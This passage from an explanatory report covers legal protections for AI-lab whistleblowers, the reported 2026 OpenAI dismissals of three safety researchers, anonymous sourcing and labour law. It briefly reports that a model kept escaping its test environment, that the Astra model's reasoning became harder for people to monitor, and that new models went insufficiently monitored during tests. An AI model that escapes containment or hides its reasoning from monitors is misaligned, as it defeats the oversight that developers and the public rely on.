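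Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy a California rule that presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Leila was dismissed after 48 days, so the rule would help her. But the company could still defeat the presumption by persuading the court that the people who dismissed her didn't know she had made the report. An employee who had signed the report would not face that defence.

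A manager may also guess wrongly who made a report and punish a colleague who said nothing. Wilson and colleagues say that state whistleblower laws typically protect people whose employer merely believes they are whistleblowers. The federal bill refers to acts "done by the covered individual", so it may not protect someone who never reported anything.

Seeking a remedy also ends the employee's anonymity. Under the federal bill, the Department of Labor would notify the employer of the complaint. Leila could prepare by giving a dated copy of her report to a lawyer, who could later confirm when she wrote it, but that would not prove what her manager knew. If she expects her manager to identify her anyway, she may be better off emailing the manager a signed report, because the dated email would prove that she raised the concern and that the company knew about it.

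## Dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 and what protects named dissenters

An employee who signs a warning can later prove that the company knew about it, but signing doesn't stop the company from dismissing them. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently spoken about the dangers of AI under their own names. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) quotes some of their posts. On 10 September, Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

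### From a leaked story to a joint letter

The events that led to the dismissals seem to have started with an anonymous leak. On 1 September, The Information published a story about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to read. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) relays the Journal's account of how OpenAI then tried to find the source. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

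At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, which had helped to assess the Hugging Face break-in. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI found the researchers' chats with him had disappearing messages turned on.

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In it they answered the accusations they had heard and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

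The company replied on X the next morning, 9 October. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (CBS News, 2026) quotes its statement that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what the information was.

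### The accusations and the answers

OpenAI has not publicly made most of the specific accusations. The researchers were responding to what the company had told them privately, what journalists had reported and what staff were saying to each other.

| Accusation | Where it came from | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| They leaked the Astra story | OpenAI's leak inquiry, according to the Journal | They were not the source and don't know who was. The story harmed their own work on keeping models' reasoning readable. |
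| Korbak communicated improperly with METR, the outside evaluator | OpenAI told Korbak, but not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still developing. |
| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI told Balesni | He worked with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details. |
| Wang opened an executive's email | OpenAI told Wang | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |
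| They shared a board-level memo | Rumours among staff | Nobody had raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake. |

No one disputes that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, that Balesni also worked on it, and that both dealt with outside safety organisations. When OpenAI spoke to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, it described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. This conflicts with the reason Korbak says he heard, and there is apparently no document to settle it.

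Outsiders can't tell what information left the company, who had approved sharing it or what the rules said at the time. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was developing them during an unprecedented investigation. If the researchers are right, there may have been no settled rule for Korbak to break, but he would also find it hard to prove that he had complied.

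OpenAI and the researchers could both be sincere. Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Suppose Balesni told a researcher at another company that a model's reasoning had become harder to read, but left out the technique responsible. He might think he had removed everything sensitive, while a security officer might think the change in the model's reasoning was the important part.

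The timing is also inconclusive. OpenAI dismissed the researchers three weeks after they criticised it, which fits retaliation, and a month after the Astra story, which fits a leak inquiry. Tech Times UK found no reporting that linked their public comments to their dismissals. The disappearing messages are weak evidence too, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, though here they may have erased the record that would have cleared the researchers.

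Comparing the three with other staff would provide better evidence. If colleagues who had never criticised the company sent outsiders similar messages and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaking, and The Information noted that both had spent time on safety work. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Those two dismissals are too few to establish whether the company enforces its secrecy rules strictly against everyone or mainly against people it finds troublesome.

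### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Full answers would settle much of the dispute, but the Democrats were in the House minority and could not force the company to respond.

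Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The break-in suggests the employees were right to worry, but their warning didn't prevent it, even though they had told the people with the power to act.

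No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dismissals by early December, and none of the three is publicly known to have sued. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, did sue. He says the company dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns about its Grok chatbot to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His claims are still allegations, but a lawsuit can get him a court order for the company's internal messages, which a public letter can't.

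### What anonymity could have done

Korbak could not have done his job anonymously, because METR needed someone who could find the right records, explain them and speak for the company. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping AI reasoning readable, and they could not have negotiated without knowing whom Balesni represented.

He or Korbak could have sent a separate anonymous warning. If Korbak had thought managers were ignoring the problem with Astra's reasoning, he could have used the company's Integrity Line or asked a lawyer to write on his behalf. But he had worked on finding the cause of the problem, so a detailed report would have pointed to him and a few colleagues.

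If the three are telling the truth, The Information's source is still unidentified, and OpenAI's search for that person led it to people who had nothing to do with the story. Free Press Journal, again relaying the Journal, says the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep AI systems open to scrutiny, which would have made them obvious suspects. An anonymous leak can therefore put named critics at risk even if they had no part in it.

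The inquiry also shows that encryption doesn't protect a report made on a personal phone once the owner unlocks the phone for an investigator. California restricts employers' requests to see personal messages, except in misconduct investigations. An employee can refuse, but that may look suspicious.

Someone in Korbak's position would have gained more from written permission. Before the investigation began, OpenAI could have listed the records he could give METR, the channels he could use and the manager to ask about anything else. An investigator could then have compared his messages with the list. Korbak and colleagues similarly urge OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

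### What the joint letter achieved

The letter forced a reply within a day, but the reply contained almost no new information. The letter did not get the three their jobs back, and a long list of names could not have protected jobs they had already lost. The letter also does not amount to three independent accounts of the same events. Korbak, for example, can't confirm from his own experience when Wang reported the executive's email.

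Its main value is that its details can be checked. IT records should show whether Wang asked for her access to be removed before she opened the email, and Balesni's managers know whether he consulted them. OpenAI could check both claims in an afternoon. Anyone who later obtains the records, such as a court or a congressional committee, will know what to look for.

Besides defending their own conduct, the researchers used the attention to urge OpenAI not to make its models any harder to monitor and to keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors. Altman had publicly supported giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks before the dismissals.

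Koch, writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), sees a contradiction in OpenAI promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for allegedly doing so. The contradiction is only partial, because a company can give evaluators wide access and still object to an employee choosing what to send them. But evaluators depend on staff answering questions freely, and staff may stop if they can't tell which answers could get them dismissed.

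The lawmakers' letter followed three weeks later. The researchers' letter probably helped prompt it, but so did the Journal's reporting, and Casar had already been questioning OpenAI in August.

The publicity may also have discouraged other employees from speaking up. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She was urging her former colleagues to take a stand, but a worried employee could just as easily conclude that it was safer to keep quiet.

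### A named resignation and two dozen unnamed sources

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic before anyone could dismiss him. Announcing his resignation on X on 8 September, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the concerns of people building AI when he promised a bill to pause its development.

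The employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who told Axios that unreleased models were hard to contain stayed unnamed in its report of 24 November.

| | Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Coxon | Axios's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | National news and a letter from 20 members of Congress | More than 100 million people overnight | National news |
| Detail | A lot about their dismissals, less about the models | Little, mostly about the companies' motives and the future | Claims about unreleased models, without the test results |
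| What outsiders can check | Their identities, but not the company's records | His identity and public events, but not his forecasts | Neither the sources nor the tests |
| Company response | A denial within a day, without specifics | No immediate comment from either company | Both companies said safety could slow their releases |
| Known personal cost | Their jobs, before they wrote the letter | His job, which he gave up | None |

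Coxon reached by far the most people but gave them the least new information. Readers could confirm that he had worked at both companies and so had a chance to see how they behaved, but they could not confirm his claim that superhuman systems would arrive soon. His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, because people seldom give up a well-paid job for a publicity stunt. He also denied that it was one.

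Axios's sources told outsiders something they didn't already know. If a model keeps escaping from its test environment, the public has more reason to care about that than about one researcher's forecast. But readers have to take the claim on trust, relying mainly on the reporter.

### How a newsroom vouches for people it won't name

A careful newsroom handles an unnamed source roughly like this:

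1. The reporter confirms the person's name and job, for example through employment records or former colleagues.
2. The reporter asks how the person knows. Someone who ran a test is a better source for its result than someone who heard about it at lunch.
3. The reporter looks for a document or a second person who learned the same thing separately.
4. An editor reviews the sourcing and may ask for the name.
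5. The newsroom puts the claims to the company, then describes the source as precisely as it safely can.

The Associated Press, for example, allows unnamed sources only with a manager's approval and only for important information that it can't get on the record, not for opinion or speculation. By that standard, a reporter could use an unnamed source for "the model left its test environment twice in October." "We may never be able to contain it" is closer to a prediction, although a reporter could still count how many insiders believe it.

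Readers see very little of this work. Axios described its sources as people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, which could mean an engineer who watched a model escape or a manager who read a summary. A description such as "three people who took part in the tests" would tell readers more, but it would also leave the companies with far fewer suspects.

A newsroom risks its reputation if it invents or misjudges a source, so its report is stronger evidence than an unsigned post. The companies' replies add a little support, because both discussed slowing down instead of calling the story false, but a company may have many reasons not to deny a story.

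The sources also depend on the reporter to keep their identities secret. California's shield law generally prevents a court from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source, but federal courts offer weaker protection. Neither protection stops an employer from questioning its own staff, as OpenAI did after the Astra story.

### When labour law protects employees who act together

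Whistleblower statutes mostly protect people because of what they report, whereas the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together, even without a union. Their activity must be "concerted" and for "mutual aid or protection", which broadly means improving their lives as employees.

The Supreme Court applied this protection broadly in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). Seven workers in a Baltimore machine shop walked out on a bitterly cold day because the heating had failed, and the company fired them. They had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving, but the court ruled that the law protected them.

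A person acting alone usually gets no such protection. The *Meyers Industries* decisions of 1984 and 1986, by the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, concerned a driver who lost his job after complaining about his truck's faulty brakes and refusing to drive it. The board decided that he had acted only for himself, but it accepted that one person can be protected when trying to start group action or bringing a group's complaint to management. An engineer who asks colleagues to sign a letter about their contracts could therefore be covered before anyone signs.

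The National Labor Relations Act does not protect supervisors or managers. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, reasoning that employers need the loyalty of the people who hire, discipline and direct staff for them. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded employees who shape and carry out company policy. In 1980, it treated professors at Yeshiva University as managers because they largely decided what the university taught and how.

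This could be a serious problem for senior safety researchers. Someone who runs tests and reports the results is probably an employee under the act. But Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy, and Wang had helped to lead its programme for arguing that models are safe, so OpenAI could say that they made policy. Whether they did would depend on how much power they had in practice, and their job titles alone would not settle it.

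The purpose requirement is probably a bigger obstacle for people warning about AI. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees can seek better conditions by appealing to lawmakers and others outside their workplace, but it said that some causes are too remote from their interests as employees. The board applied that limit in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), after two nurses called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. It found that they had called on behalf of the patients, not themselves, so the act did not protect the calls.

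A letter warning that a model could help someone build a biological weapon looks a lot like the nurses' call. The signers could argue that a catastrophe would kill them too, but it would threaten them as members of the public, not through their working conditions. The statement on pacing AI that Wang and Coxon signed in July has the same weakness, and the executives who signed it would be excluded from protection anyway.

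Workers who publicly criticise their employer's product can also lose legal protection. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Mentioning the dispute doesn't always protect workers. Staff at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis put up posters that asked for paid sick leave and suggested that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that the posters were too disloyal to be protected.

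On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people the next day, and the organisers later put the total at about 50. Some of the dismissed workers said they had not joined the sit-ins, but Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity.

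The workers complained to the labour board that Google had punished them for a peaceful protest about their working conditions. Employees may well have a stake in how a customer uses their work, but a contract with a foreign government is further from their own conditions than a broken furnace. Occupying an office also weakens a claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that the National Labor Relations Act did not protect workers who had seized their employer's buildings. A worker who only signed a petition, or whom Google wrongly believed to have joined the sit-in, would have a better case on that point.

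The three OpenAI researchers would have their own difficulties. Their joint letter came out after they were dismissed, so it can't have caused the dismissals. Korbak talked to METR as part of his job, and the September posts were individual. Their internal campaign for readable AI reasoning might count as acting together, but its purpose was AI safety. They would have six months from the dismissals, until about 1 April 2027, to file a charge. The board's general counsel would then decide whether to pursue it, and a win could restore their jobs and lost pay.

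Current employees could improve their position by making demands about their own work. "Give us written rules for talking to evaluators, and don't dismiss anyone who follows them" is much closer to a demand about working conditions than "Stop releasing models that can help build weapons," which is about public safety. The demand for written rules would probably have a better chance of protection if several non-managers made it together.
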